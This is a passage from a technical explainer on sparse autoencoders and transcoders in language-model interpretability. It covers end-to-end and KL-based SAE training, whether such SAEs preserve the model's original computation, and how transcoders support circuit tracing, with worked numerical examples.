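Karvonen recalculates $\alpha$ for every batch. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, then $\alpha$ is 500 and both terms equal 100. The loss averages them, so it stays at 100 and any sparsity penalty from the first phase keeps its relative strength. Recalculating $\alpha$ also avoids having to tune it by hand, which would be awkward because the ratio of squared error to KL divergence ranged from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model and layer.

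The other group used KL divergence and squared error together throughout training. This baseline differs slightly from both of Braun and colleagues' end-to-end losses because it includes the squared error at the SAE's own layer. In a separate test, finetuning on KL divergence alone gave almost the same cross-entropy loss but much worse reconstruction.

The finetune removed 20–50% of the loss increase, so an SAE that had raised the model's loss by 0.10 would raise it by 0.05 to 0.08 afterwards. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents. With 40, 80 or 160 latents active per token, the short finetune matched or beat full end-to-end training and took about half as long. With 20 active latents, it did worse than full end-to-end training, and the loss was still falling when training ended.

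The savings could be much larger in practice. Researchers often train several SAEs on one set of saved activations, and they can stop running the model at the layer they need. Full end-to-end training allows neither. Karvonen estimates that, for six SAEs on a middle layer, running the model could take up to 48 times as much compute. A finetune has the same restrictions, but only for the last few percent of training.

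At 160 active latents, an SAE trained only on squared error did as well as one trained end-to-end throughout, or slightly better. This doesn't fit the large, consistent advantage of end-to-end training in GPT-2 small. One possible reason is that an L1 penalty caused shrinkage in Braun and colleagues' local SAEs, so some of the original gap might have come from a weak baseline. Karvonen's end-to-end runs also processed one text sequence at a time, so each update used closely related tokens, which could have hurt their performance.

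### Wrong features or a simple error?

Braun and colleagues took the gap in loss as evidence that local SAEs learn features that aren't the most important ones for the model. Several repairs that take less compute than end-to-end training suggest that the gap can be closed without replacing many of the latents, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE fixed and finetuned the language model around it with LoRA, which adds a low-rank correction to the model's weight matrices. This reduced the loss increase from inserting the SAE by 30–55%. The method reached the same loss as end-to-end SAEs 3 to 20 times faster on Gemma-2-2B and 2 to 10 times faster on Llama-3.2-1B.

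LoRA changes the model, so a good result no longer shows that the SAE describes the original model's features. Karvonen's finetune doesn't change the model, and it gave a slightly lower loss in a direct comparison. But LoRA's success shows that adapting the model can close much of the loss gap without changing any of the SAE's latents.

Karvonen also tried adding a small linear layer or a small MLP after the SAE. Each achieved about 60% of the improvement from finetuning the SAE, but adding one to a finetuned SAE made little difference. The added layers and finetuning therefore seem to fix mostly the same error. A rank-2 LoRA correction to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the improvement. In the decoder, a rank-2 correction can only shift the latents' directions along one shared plane, so it can't give thousands of latents new and unrelated directions.

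This weakens the case that a better loss means better features. A simple correction to the whole dictionary can produce at least half of the improvement from the finetune, though the rest could still come from changes to individual latents. The experiments also can't rule out that full end-to-end training reaches a similar loss with different features.

There is some evidence that it does. Karvonen scored the SAEs on SAEBench, a set of tests that measure how well latents match known concepts and how cleanly researchers can use them to change a model's behaviour. SAEs with full end-to-end training scored notably lower than the others on several tests, despite a similar cross-entropy loss. One of these tests was RAVEL, which measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as the country it's in, without altering another, such as the language people speak there.

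The short finetune improved RAVEL scores for SAEs with an L1 penalty but lowered them for TopK SAEs. On a test of removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, it helped the TopK SAEs and hurt the ones with an L1 penalty.

Karvonen suggests that the low scores after full end-to-end training might come from the unshuffled data. A larger batch should reduce that problem, but raising the batch from 2 sequences to 32 made little difference in the short finetune, and nobody had repeated the test for full end-to-end training. Alternatively, the end-to-end latents may be closer to what the model computes, and the model's own features may be more tangled than the concepts in the benchmark. We can't distinguish these explanations from the scores alone, because SAEBench compares latents with human concepts, not with the steps of the model's computation.

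## Whether end-to-end training preserves the original computation

Later layers can often make the same prediction from different activations, so an end-to-end SAE might match the model's output through computations that the original model doesn't use. Its latents would then be a poor guide to how the original model works.

### Two routes to the same logits

Suppose a layer has two activations, $s$ and $t$. In the original model, $s$ is high when the subject of the sentence is plural, and $t$ is high just after the word "How". The next layer computes $u = \text{ReLU}(s)$ and $w = \text{ReLU}(t)$, and the logit for "are" exceeds the logit for "is" by $u + 2w$.

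After "The cars", the original activation is $(2, 0)$. The table compares two possible SAE outputs, each from a single latent.

| SAE output | Next layer $(u, w)$ | Logit difference | L1 penalty | Squared error in next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ | 2 | $2\phi$ | 0 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 2 | $\phi$ | 5 |

The logits are identical, so the KL divergence is zero in both cases. The plain end-to-end loss is lower for $(0, 1)$, because that latent needs only half the strength. But $(0, 1)$ produces "are" through the unit that normally responds to "How", while the original model uses the unit for plural subjects.

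This latent still fires on plural subjects, so someone who looked only at the text that activates it wouldn't notice the problem. Tracing its effect through the next layer would then mislead them. The downstream reconstruction term that Braun and colleagues added would penalise the switch.

### Errors in the later layers

Braun and colleagues looked for such changes in GPT-2 small by comparing each later layer's activations with and without the SAE in place. Among layer 6 SAEs that increased the loss by similar amounts, the plain end-to-end SAE caused a much larger squared error than the local SAE at every later layer. When the end-to-end SAE was trained with the downstream term, its error in the later layers was almost the same as the local SAE's. SAEs at layers 2 and 10 followed the same pattern.

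The team concluded that the plain SAE's activations take a different path through the network. But part of the error is only a difference in scale. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation to centre the residual stream and rescale it to a standard size before passing it to each sublayer. An SAE can therefore shorten the whole stream, which lowers the L1 penalty, and still give the next sublayer nearly the same input. The table gives each SAE's average output length as a fraction of the original length, excluding the first token.

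| Layer | Local | End-to-end | With downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

This shrinking does some harm. At layer 6, the stream has only 31% of its normal length, but the next sublayer adds an output of normal size, so that output counts for about three times as much as it should. When the team rescaled the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs preserved much more of the variance in later layers, but the three kinds of SAE still differed in the same way.

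The residual stream also carries errors forward. If an SAE changes a component that no later sublayer reads, the error stays in the stream up to the last layer, even though every sublayer computes the same thing as before. A large error in later layers is therefore a warning that the computation may have changed, but it doesn't measure how much.

### Agreement between training runs

Braun and colleagues also trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the choice of training text. Local SAEs from two seeds learned similar directions, and so did SAEs with the downstream term. Plain end-to-end SAEs from two seeds learned quite different directions, although their L0 and loss increase were about the same. Many different dictionaries can therefore produce nearly the same predictions.

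This comparison used decoder directions, which determine what a latent writes. The latents could still have fired on the same tokens in both runs, which would have made them useful for learning what the model responds to. One reader checked and found that the sets of activating tokens also overlapped much less between seeds for the plain end-to-end SAEs.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for transcoders in a small four-layer language model. The average cosine similarity between each latent and the closest one from a second run was 0.81 for transcoders trained to match each MLP's output and 0.44 for those trained to match the model's final output.

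Reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable latents either. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of SAE latents with a match in a second run fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that stable latents in GPT-2 are more common in deeper layers.

Two very different dictionaries can't both be correct if a model has only one correct set of features, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many decompositions could be equally faithful. Their own method, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, scored only about 0.5 on the same measure.

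Stability could also have little to do with the model's own features. An SAE trained with the downstream term may be stable because, like a local SAE, it has to reproduce particular activations. Its directions are much closer to the local SAE's than those of the plain end-to-end SAE are. However, its directions fall into two groups by similarity, and those in one group are very different from anything in the local SAE. If the downstream term helps find features that local training misses, they are probably in this group.

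### Feature splitting

A dictionary with a lot of feature splitting should contain many latents that point in almost the same direction. Braun and colleagues measured each latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. At layer 6, the average similarity was 0.166 higher in the local SAE than in the plain end-to-end SAE, and 0.04 higher than in the end-to-end SAE with the downstream term. Both differences are well outside the margin of error, and the local SAE's larger number of live latents doesn't explain them.

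This suggests that local SAEs make some fine distinctions that help reconstruction but hardly affect the output. For the plain end-to-end SAE, though, low similarity is weaker evidence of less splitting. In the example with "are", one latent for plural subjects could write along $s$ and another along $t$, so their cosine similarity would be zero even though both represent the same feature.

The team also plotted the directions from the local SAE and the version with the downstream term on a two-dimensional map, and examined areas where one SAE had more directions than the other. The table gives the number of latents in five areas of the layer 6 map.

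| What most latents in the area respond to or predict | Local | With downstream term |
|---|---|---|
| The words "by" and "from" | 31 | 20 |
| The word "at" | 19 | 11 |
| Upcoming words that start a new point, such as "However" | 67 | 3 |
| Positions late in the text | 91 | 18 |
| The marker between documents, and some line breaks | 2 | 48 |

When the SAE is trained with the downstream term, each latent in the first area fires on "by" or "from" in many contexts, while the local SAE has separate latents for phrases like "led by". This fits the idea that end-to-end training removes distinctions the model doesn't need.

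The other areas are less clear. In the third area, one local latent fires at full stops in technical text, where "Additionally" is a likely next word, and another fires at full stops in recipes, where "Then" is likely, so the distinction does affect the prediction. A separate area has similar latents, 19 from the downstream version and 8 from the local SAE, so the gap is smaller than it appears from the third row. The downstream version also has far more latents for the marker between documents, so it doesn't always split features less than the local SAE does.

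### Interpretability scores

To check that the downstream version wasn't harder to understand than the local one, the team calculated automated interpretability scores for about 200 random latents from each SAE. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the descriptions and GPT-3.5 Turbo made the predictions.

At a similar L0, the scores did not differ significantly at any of the three layers. At a similar loss increase, the downstream version scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6. The difference of 0.02 at layer 10 could easily be due to chance.

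The advantage disappears at a similar L0, so it probably comes mainly from having fewer active latents rather than better directions. At layer 10, though, the downstream version had fewer than half as many active latents and still scored about the same, which doesn't quite fit this explanation. These scores depend only on when a latent fires, so they can't detect a latent that affects the output through the wrong path.

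### A direction the model barely uses

The best evidence for the downstream version comes from the direction of greatest variance before layer 10. This direction hardly affects GPT-2's output after the first position, but the local SAE still reproduces it there. The downstream version mostly drops it at those later positions, where the correlation between the SAE's input and output along the direction is 0.262. At the first position, where the activations are huge, the correlation is 0.996.

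The downstream version also has only two latents in the cluster that points partly away from this direction, while the local SAE has 593. The resampling test that showed the direction has a small effect doesn't involve an SAE, so it is independent evidence that the downstream version dropped something unimportant.

However, the downstream term can make this hard. Leaving out an unused component of the residual stream causes an error in every later layer, and the term penalises all these errors. At layer 10, the term's weight was only a fiftieth of its value at layers 2 and 6, which may be why the SAE could drop the direction there.

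### Colour and shape again

End-to-end training doesn't solve the colour-and-shape case, even with the downstream term. This conclusion comes from reasoning about the losses, not from an experiment. Separate latents for "red" and "square" produce the same activation as one composed latent, so the KL divergence and the downstream error are zero for both codes. The sparsity penalty is lower for the composed latent ($1.41\phi$ against $2\phi$), so all three training losses are lower too, even if later layers read colour and shape separately.

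The KL and downstream terms depend only on the SAE's output, not on how the latents add up to it. They can change what an SAE reconstructs, but they don't favor one way of dividing a perfect reconstruction among its latents over another.

End-to-end training does help when the model ignores one of the two properties. Suppose later layers use shape but never colour. A plain end-to-end SAE can leave out colour and represent every square with one latent of strength 1, for a penalty of $\phi$. The composed latent has a higher penalty of $1.41\phi$, so training favours the shape latents. A local SAE would still learn the composed latents, because it has to reconstruct colour.

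The downstream term can undo this improvement. Colour stays in the residual stream even though no later sublayer reads it, so omitting it causes a squared error of 1 in each later layer. This error can add nearly $\beta$ to the loss, while omitting colour saves only $0.41\phi$. If $\beta$ is much larger than $\phi$, the SAE will go back to composed latents.

Choosing $\beta$ is therefore a compromise. A small value lets the SAE drop what the model doesn't use, but also leaves it freer to reach the prediction through a different computation.

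### Tests on other models

Finetuning SAEs on KL divergence alone gave poor reconstruction, which Karvonen attributes to the many plausible paths through a model. When the finetuning loss also included squared error, the decoder weights changed more than the encoder weights in three of the four SAEs Karvonen measured. Matching the output may therefore leave more freedom in what latents write than in what they detect, although the encoder weights changed more in the fourth SAE.

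Keeping later activations close to the original ones may not be enough to preserve the computation either. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version of it trained to reason at length. At each of the 28 layers, they trained a transcoder to supply the difference between the two versions' MLPs. Adding these transcoders to the original model's MLPs approximates the reasoning model.

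Their loss includes KL divergence and the squared error at every layer, much like the loss with the downstream term. It also includes a "bridging loss", which takes the activations partway through either the approximation or the reasoning model, runs them through the remaining layers of the other, and penalises any change in the final prediction.

When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging loss, the squared error stayed low, but the predictions became much worse if they replaced only some of the reasoning model's layers. So an approximation can have a small squared error at every layer and still work badly with the original layers. With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always did less damage than replacing all of them. This is partly because the loss covers replacing the first or last several layers. Replacing a single middle layer is a better test because the loss doesn't cover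 it directly, and the approximation did well there too.

Bushnaq and colleagues found clearer signs of a changed computation when they replaced all four MLPs of their small model with transcoders trained only on KL divergence. They trained one set of transcoders with inputs from the original model and another with inputs that already contained the errors of transcoders in earlier layers. Accurate copies of the MLPs would work about equally well with either input.

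These transcoders worked well only on the kind of input they were trained on. Those trained on the original activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 on those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when their inputs contained earlier errors. Those trained on inputs with the errors raised it by as little as 0.32 on such inputs, but by about 1.6 to 2.2 on the original activations. The team concluded that transcoders trained with the errors had learned both to approximate the MLPs and to compensate for the errors.

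Transcoders trained separately, with the other three MLPs left in place, were much less fragile. Each raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 on average when used alone, and all four together raised it by 0.56 to 0.99. Four separate increases would add up to 0.52 to 0.76, so much of the combined damage could be accumulated error. An end-to-end SAE on one layer is most like this case, because there are no earlier replacements whose errors it could learn to correct. It could still take an unusual route through the later layers, as in the "are" example.

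## Transcoders: replacing an MLP with a sparse one

End-to-end training uses everything the model does after a layer, but the resulting SAE still describes a single activation. It can show which features are present before or after an MLP, but not how the MLP computes the later features from the earlier ones. A transcoder is a wide, sparsely active network trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Researchers can read connections between features from its weights and follow them through the model to look for a circuit, which is the set of features and connections that produces a particular behaviour.

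### Why MLPs make circuits hard to trace

Suppose a researcher has trained one SAE on the input to an MLP and another on its output, and wants to know how strongly latent A before the MLP affects latent C after it. When A is active, it adds its decoder direction $d_A$ to the MLP's input $x$. C reads the MLP's output with its encoder direction $e_C$. If neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$, bias $b_j$ and output weights $v_j$, the derivative of C's input with respect to A's activation is

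$$\sum_j (e_C \cdot v_j)\; \sigma'(w_j \cdot x + b_j)\; (w_j \cdot d_A) .$$

The two dot products with $e_C$ and $d_A$ depend only on fixed vectors, but $\sigma'$, the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity, depends on everything else in $x$. For a ReLU neuron, the slope is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

The table gives an example with three ReLU neurons, of which different ones are on in two pieces of text.

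| Neuron | Product of fixed terms | Slope on text 1 | Slope on text 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Derivative | | 2.5 | −1.5 |

A excites C on text 1 and inhibits it on text 2. The average derivative is 0.5, which describes neither case.

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, and an SAE latent typically involves very many of them. Dunefsky and colleagues argue that a researcher must therefore either include all the neurons, which makes the circuit too large to understand, or use the derivative on one input, which mixes up the MLP's general behavior with what is specific to that input. Jacobian SAEs make most of these derivatives small, but the remaining ones can still change from token to token.

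The gated MLPs in most recent models have the same problem. Each of their neurons multiplies two values computed from the input, so the effect of changing one value depends on the other even while the neuron stays on.

### Early versions

Dunefsky and colleagues credit the basic idea of transcoders to Li and colleagues and to Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. Li and colleagues tried it in 2023 under the name "MLP stretchers". The resulting dictionaries seemed decent, but the researchers didn't take the work further.

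In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* described three versions. The first predicted the neurons' values after the nonlinearity from their values before it. The second predicted the MLP's whole output from the residual stream before the MLP, which is what a transcoder does. The third, still at a very early stage, tried to do the same for an attention layer. The two MLP versions gave interpretable features, though the team couldn't say whether these were better or worse than an ordinary SAE's. The main attraction was that the sparse network's weights connect directly to the residual stream, so researchers could extend the linear analysis of attention-only models to models with MLPs.

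On April 30, 2024, Dunefsky's *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models* presented a full method for tracing circuits this way. In May, *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, by Ge, Zhu and colleagues, proposed almost the same method. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda followed with a longer paper in June, which later appeared at NeurIPS.

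### Architecture and loss

Let $x$ be the vector the MLP reads, after layer normalisation, and let $\text{MLP}(x)$ be the vector it adds to the residual stream. A transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = \sum_i z_i d_i + b_d ,$$

and training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \phi \sum_i |z_i| .$$

A transcoder uses the same equations as an SAE, except that its output has to match the MLP's output for a given input rather than the input itself.

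| Network | Reads | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE before the MLP | $x$ | $x$ |
| SAE after the MLP | $\text{MLP}(x)$ | $\text{MLP}(x)$ |
| Transcoder | $x$ | $\text{MLP}(x)$ |

Latent $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which is row $i$ of $W_e$, and a decoder vector $d_i$. In an SAE, both vectors belong to the same space and tend to point in similar directions, because the latent has to detect the component that it restores. In a transcoder, the encoder vector belongs to the space of MLP inputs and the decoder vector to the space of MLP outputs. The two vectors have the same number of coordinates, but they might be unrelated. For example, a latent could detect the word "San" and write a direction that makes "Francisco" more likely. The step from the encoder vector to the decoder vector describes something the MLP computes.

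Like a local SAE, a transcoder trains on saved data, here pairs of MLP inputs and outputs, and its loss doesn't involve the later layers. It therefore has to reproduce the MLP's whole output, including any part that later layers don't use. But the loss doesn't include the neurons' activations, so a pattern among the neurons that doesn't affect the MLP's output doesn't affect the loss.

The method also doesn't depend on the MLP's internal design. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses ReLU transcoders with 163,840 latents each for the Qwen-3 models, whose MLPs are gated.

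A transcoder resembles an ordinary MLP, since both have two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. Ge and colleagues argue that the transcoder's nonlinearity is acceptable when the MLP's isn't because of which units the researcher uses as nodes. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the neurons' nonlinearities lie between the nodes and change the strength of the connections. In a transcoder, each nonlinearity is inside a node, where it determines whether that latent is active, and the connections between latents are linear. This is useful only if the latents are interpretable and few are active at once, which is the purpose of the sparsity penalty.

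### Attribution between two latents

Suppose a researcher has trained transcoders for several layers and wants to explain why latent C is active in a late one. C's activation depends on $e_C \cdot x'$, where $x'$ is the input to that layer's MLP. Leaving layer normalisation aside, $x'$ is the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Replacing each earlier MLP output with its transcoder's output gives

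$$e_C \cdot x' = \sum_i z_i\, (d_i \cdot e_C) + \text{other terms},$$

where the sum covers every latent in the earlier transcoders. The other terms come from the embedding, attention, the decoder biases and the transcoders' errors.

The contribution of an earlier latent A to C is therefore

$$z_A \,(d_A \cdot e_C) .$$

The activation $z_A$, the input-dependent term, changes with the text, while the dot product $d_A \cdot e_C$, the input-invariant term, depends only on the transcoders' weights. The derivative through an MLP can't be separated this way, because the slopes of the neurons multiply every part of the sum.

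For example, suppose two earlier latents both feed C on a particular token.

| Latent | Activation | Fixed connection to C | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A contributes more on this token, although B's connection is three times as strong. On a token where A is inactive and B has an activation of 3, A contributes nothing and B contributes 4.5. The connections are the same on both tokens, so a researcher can calculate them once and then use the activations to find what each feature contributes on a given token.

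### Attribution through attention

Attention complicates this because it moves information between tokens. For each earlier token $s$, an attention head computes a weight $\alpha_{ts}$, which sets how much it copies from $s$ to the current token $t$. It then multiplies the residual stream at $s$ by a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, and by that weight. If latent A is active at token $s$, its contribution to C at token $t$ through this head is

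$$z_A \;\alpha_{ts}\; (e_C^\top W_{OV}\, d_A) .$$

With an activation of 4, an attention weight of 0.5 and a fixed term of 0.8, the contribution is 1.6. The vector $W_{OV}^\top e_C$ acts like an encoder vector at the earlier token, giving the direction the head reads from when it contributes to C. A researcher can then find which latents write along that direction and continue tracing from them.

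Ge and colleagues used this kind of calculation on a latent in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. A latent for "[" in the first layer's MLP contributed most to its activation, mostly through one attention head in the next layer. In the sequence "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the "[" latent contributed 104.1% of the in-bracket latent's activation at the "1"s and 314.2% at the "3". A contribution can exceed 100% because others are negative. By the "3", one bracket has closed, and a latent for "]" suppresses the in-bracket latent through the same head.

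### Searching for a circuit

A latent in a late layer can have tens of thousands of latents in each earlier layer as possible causes, and each of those has causes of its own. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore use a greedy search that keeps only the strongest connections at each step.

1. Choose a latent and a token at which it is active.
2. Compute the contributions to it from all earlier latents, directly and through attention heads, and keep the largest.
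3. Treat each contributor as the new end of a path, and compute what contributes to it.
4. Keep the strongest of the extended paths, and repeat for a set number of steps.
5. Merge the paths into one graph.

To measure a contribution along a longer path, multiply the first latent's activation by each connection on the path. Suppose an earlier latent D has an activation of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to latent A, so it adds 3 of A's activation of 4. A's connection to C is 0.5, so D contributes $2 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 1.5$ to C through A, which is three quarters of A's total contribution of 2.0. The calculation works because the slope of A's ReLU is 1 while A is active.

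A greedy search can miss causes that are individually small. If one latent contributes 0.5 and twenty others contribute 0.1 each, the twenty together contribute four times as much, but the search may keep only the first. A search that keeps only positive contributions would also get the bracket latent wrong, because it would omit the effect of "]".

Ge and colleagues instead start at the chosen output and calculate gradients backwards through the graph. When they reach a node whose attribution is below a threshold, they immediately remove it and stop the gradient there. Calculating all the attributions before removing weak nodes can leave in an earlier node whose high score came only through a removed node. In 20 examples of a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name, their method preserved more of the model's answer than the standard method did for graphs of the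 same size.

### De-embeddings

Because an encoder vector reads from the residual stream, a researcher can also compare it with the vectors that start the stream. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the direct effect of that token on latent $i$ is

$$E_v \cdot e_i .$$

Computing this for every token in the vocabulary gives the latent's de-embedding, which ranks the tokens by how strongly their embeddings push the latent towards activating. The ranking requires no text, so it doesn't depend on which examples a researcher samples.

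Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate this with a latent in GPT-2 small's first transcoder. The highest-scoring tokens are pieces of European surnames, mainly Polish ones, such as "kowski". This suggests that the latent detects Polish surnames. The scores depend only on the model's embeddings and the transcoder's weights.

De-embeddings are most useful in the first layer, where only one attention sublayer comes between the embedding and the MLP. In later layers, a latent may respond mainly to the outputs of earlier MLPs. For example, a researcher could rank tokens by their direct effect on a latent for sarcasm, but the ranking might be little help in predicting when the latent fires. Applying the same calculation to $W_{OV}^\top e_i$ ranks tokens by their effect through an attention head from an earlier position. This ranking measures the effect per unit of attention, so it doesn't account for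 whether the head attends to those tokens.

### What the method approximates

The attributions treat attention weights as constants, but in the model, earlier latents also affect where each head attends. Suppose a head copies a name from earlier in a sentence. With the weights held constant, a researcher can find out which latents carried the name, but not why the head attended to that name rather than another.

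Ge and colleagues fill part of this gap by analysing the attention scores separately. The score between two tokens, before the softmax, is a product of the two residual streams, so it splits into one term for each pair of latents:

$$z_p\, z_q \; (d_p^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, d_q) .$$

Here $p$ is a latent at the attending token and $q$ is a latent at the token it attends to. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are fixed. In one example, "WebM" appears in the text, and when "Web" appears again, an attention head attends from it to the earlier "M". The largest terms in the score pair a latent for "Web" at the later token with a latent at "M" for "the previous token was Web". But a softmax turns the scores into weights, so a high score has little effect if another token's score is much higher.

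Layer normalisation is another source of error. It divides by a number that depends on the whole residual stream, so each latent changes the effect of all the others. Dunefsky and colleagues treat this number as a constant, which is usually a good approximation for one latent among many. Suppose the centred stream has length 10 and a latent contributes a part of length 2 at right angles to the rest. Removing that part leaves a length of about 9.8, so the remaining contributions grow by only 2% after normalisation. If the part had length 8, removing it would leave a length of 6, and the others would grow by 67%.

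The constant also matters when comparing connections. The same dot product has half the effect at a token where the residual stream is twice as large, so even the "input-invariant" term is the same across inputs only up to this scale factor.

The last approximation is the transcoder itself. On every input,

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the error. A researcher can compute the error exactly by running both networks, and Dunefsky and colleagues include it in their graphs as error nodes. Each error node's contribution to C is $\varepsilon \cdot e_C$. This makes the contributions add up, but the error has no latents, so nobody can say what it represents or trace it further back. Ge and colleagues call such nodes uninterpretable and remove them before searching for a circuit. If the latents supply 3.5 of C's input and the errors supply 3, a graph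 without error nodes could look complete while explaining only about half of the input.

### What a fixed connection tells us

If $d_A \cdot e_C$ is large and positive, A pushes C towards being active through their direct connection whenever A is active. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance. If A was the main cause of C's activation on one input, they largely expect C to be active again when A is, unless another latent suppresses it.

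However, C also has a threshold. Suppose C has a bias of −2.5 in the example with A and B. Its input is then $2.0 + 1.5 - 2.5 = 1.0$, so it is active. Removing either A or B makes the input negative and turns C off. Each ablation therefore lowers C's activation by 1.0, although the two attributions are 2.0 and 1.5. On another token where B had an activation of 1 and A was inactive, C would be off despite its strong connection to B.

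Two latents can also have a strong connection but never be active on the same text, so the connection has no effect in practice. Some of these connections are bound to arise by chance. In 768 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.036 in size, but among 20,000 of them, about 27 would have a dot product larger than 0.108 with any given one. A list of C's strongest connections could therefore contain many that play no part in the model's behaviour. The direct connection also leaves out longer routes. A might excite C directly but also excite a latent in between that suppresses C.

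So a fixed connection is best treated as a hypothesis about real inputs. The activations show whether the two latents are active together, and an intervention can test whether A matters. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the researcher changes the latents' activations from $z$ to $z'$ and adds the difference between the two decoder outputs, $\sum_i (z'_i - z_i)\, d_i$, to the real MLP's output. To remove A in the example, the researcher would subtract $4 d_A$. The rest of the MLP's output stays the same, including the part the transcoder failed to reproduce.

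The connection is also a property of the transcoders, and the real MLP might compute the same output differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found evidence of this in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Some latents closely matched a single MLP neuron in what they read and wrote. In late layers, these "neuron features" made up around half of all latent activity. In Gemma 3 4B, they also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. The other latents generally didn't match the Jacobian and varied more between training runs.

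This makes a connection between two neuron features more likely to reflect the MLP's own weights. For other latents, the connection may accurately describe the transcoder but not the MLP. The problem could be worse in early layers, where neuron features were rare. But a Jacobian measures only the effect of tiny changes, and the training loss compares outputs, not derivatives. A latent could therefore correctly describe a large change in the MLP's output and still have the wrong derivative.

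### Skip transcoders

Part of an MLP's computation is close to linear. The GELU function in GPT-2, for example, is nearly a straight line around zero, with a slope of about one half. Neurons whose inputs stay in that range together act much like a single matrix. A sparse network approximates this part poorly because a matrix acts on every direction of its input, while the sparse network can use only a few latents for any given input.

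The simplest linear map copies its input. Copying one coordinate exactly takes two ReLU latents, since $x = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(-x)$, and one of the two is active unless $x$ is zero. Copying all 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream this way would keep 768 latents active on every token. If only 64 could be active and the coordinates were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, copying the 64 largest in magnitude would capture about 39% of the variance. A wider dictionary could do better, and real activations have more structure, but most of the active latents would still be used for copying, which a single matrix can do exactly.

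A skip transcoder adds that matrix:

$$\text{SkipTC}(x) = \sum_i z_i d_i + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b_d .$$

$W_{\text{skip}}$ is trained together with the other weights and has no sparsity penalty, so the latents can be used for whatever the linear path can't represent.

Circuit tracing still works, because the new path is linear. An earlier latent A can reach C through it with a contribution of

$$z_A\, (e_C^\top W_{\text{skip}}\, d_A) ,$$

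which is again an activation multiplied by a fixed term. However, the linear path isn't sparse. It passes on some version of every feature in its input, and it has no latents that a researcher could label. If it does a large share of the work, the transcoder explains less of the MLP than its low error suggests.

The linear path can also change what the latents represent. Suppose an MLP has one neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 4. An ordinary transcoder can copy the neuron with one latent, which is active on 80% of inputs and has an average activation of 1.6. A skip transcoder can use the identity

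$$\text{ReLU}(x) = x + \text{ReLU}(-x) .$$

It passes $x$ through the linear path and uses a latent to cancel the negative values. This latent is active on only 20% of inputs, with an average activation of 0.1, so its sparsity penalty is much lower. The output is identical, but the latent is active exactly when the real neuron is off.

It is also unclear how much the linear part matters to the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced Gemma 3 4B's MLPs with only their most active neurons, followed by a learned linear correction. Adding more terms, including a linear path from the layer's input, brought the replacement's outputs closer to the original MLPs' outputs but didn't reduce the KL divergence of the model's predictions. This experiment used neurons instead of transcoder latents, so a skip path might help more in a transcoder.

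## How transcoder features compare with sparse autoencoder features

Transcoders make circuits easier to trace, but this is useful only if their latents are about as good as an SAE's. Studies that compare the two often mix three claims:

- People can describe transcoder latents more easily.
- The model's loss rises less when a transcoder replaces the MLP than when an SAE replaces the MLP's output.
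- Transcoder latents are closer to features of the model, the units that its own computation uses.

Each claim could be true without the others. For example, an MLP's own neurons reproduce its output perfectly, but most of them are hard to describe.

### Where to put the SAE

Researchers could compare a transcoder with an SAE on either the MLP's input or its output. The right choice depends on the claim.

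People describe a latent by looking at when it fires, which depends on its encoder. A comparison of descriptions should therefore use an SAE trained on the transcoder's input, so that both encoders read the same vectors. For comparing losses, the SAE should be trained on the output that the transcoder predicts, because both then replace the same activations.

Comparing transcoders with output SAEs could make transcoder latents look easier to describe than they are. Suppose an MLP responds to "San" by making "Francisco" more likely. A transcoder latent can fire whenever the input contains "San". An output SAE latent has to detect the direction that makes "Francisco" more likely, which the MLP might also write in a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge. The transcoder latent would then have the simpler description, even if both latents were correct.

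### Human ratings and automated scores

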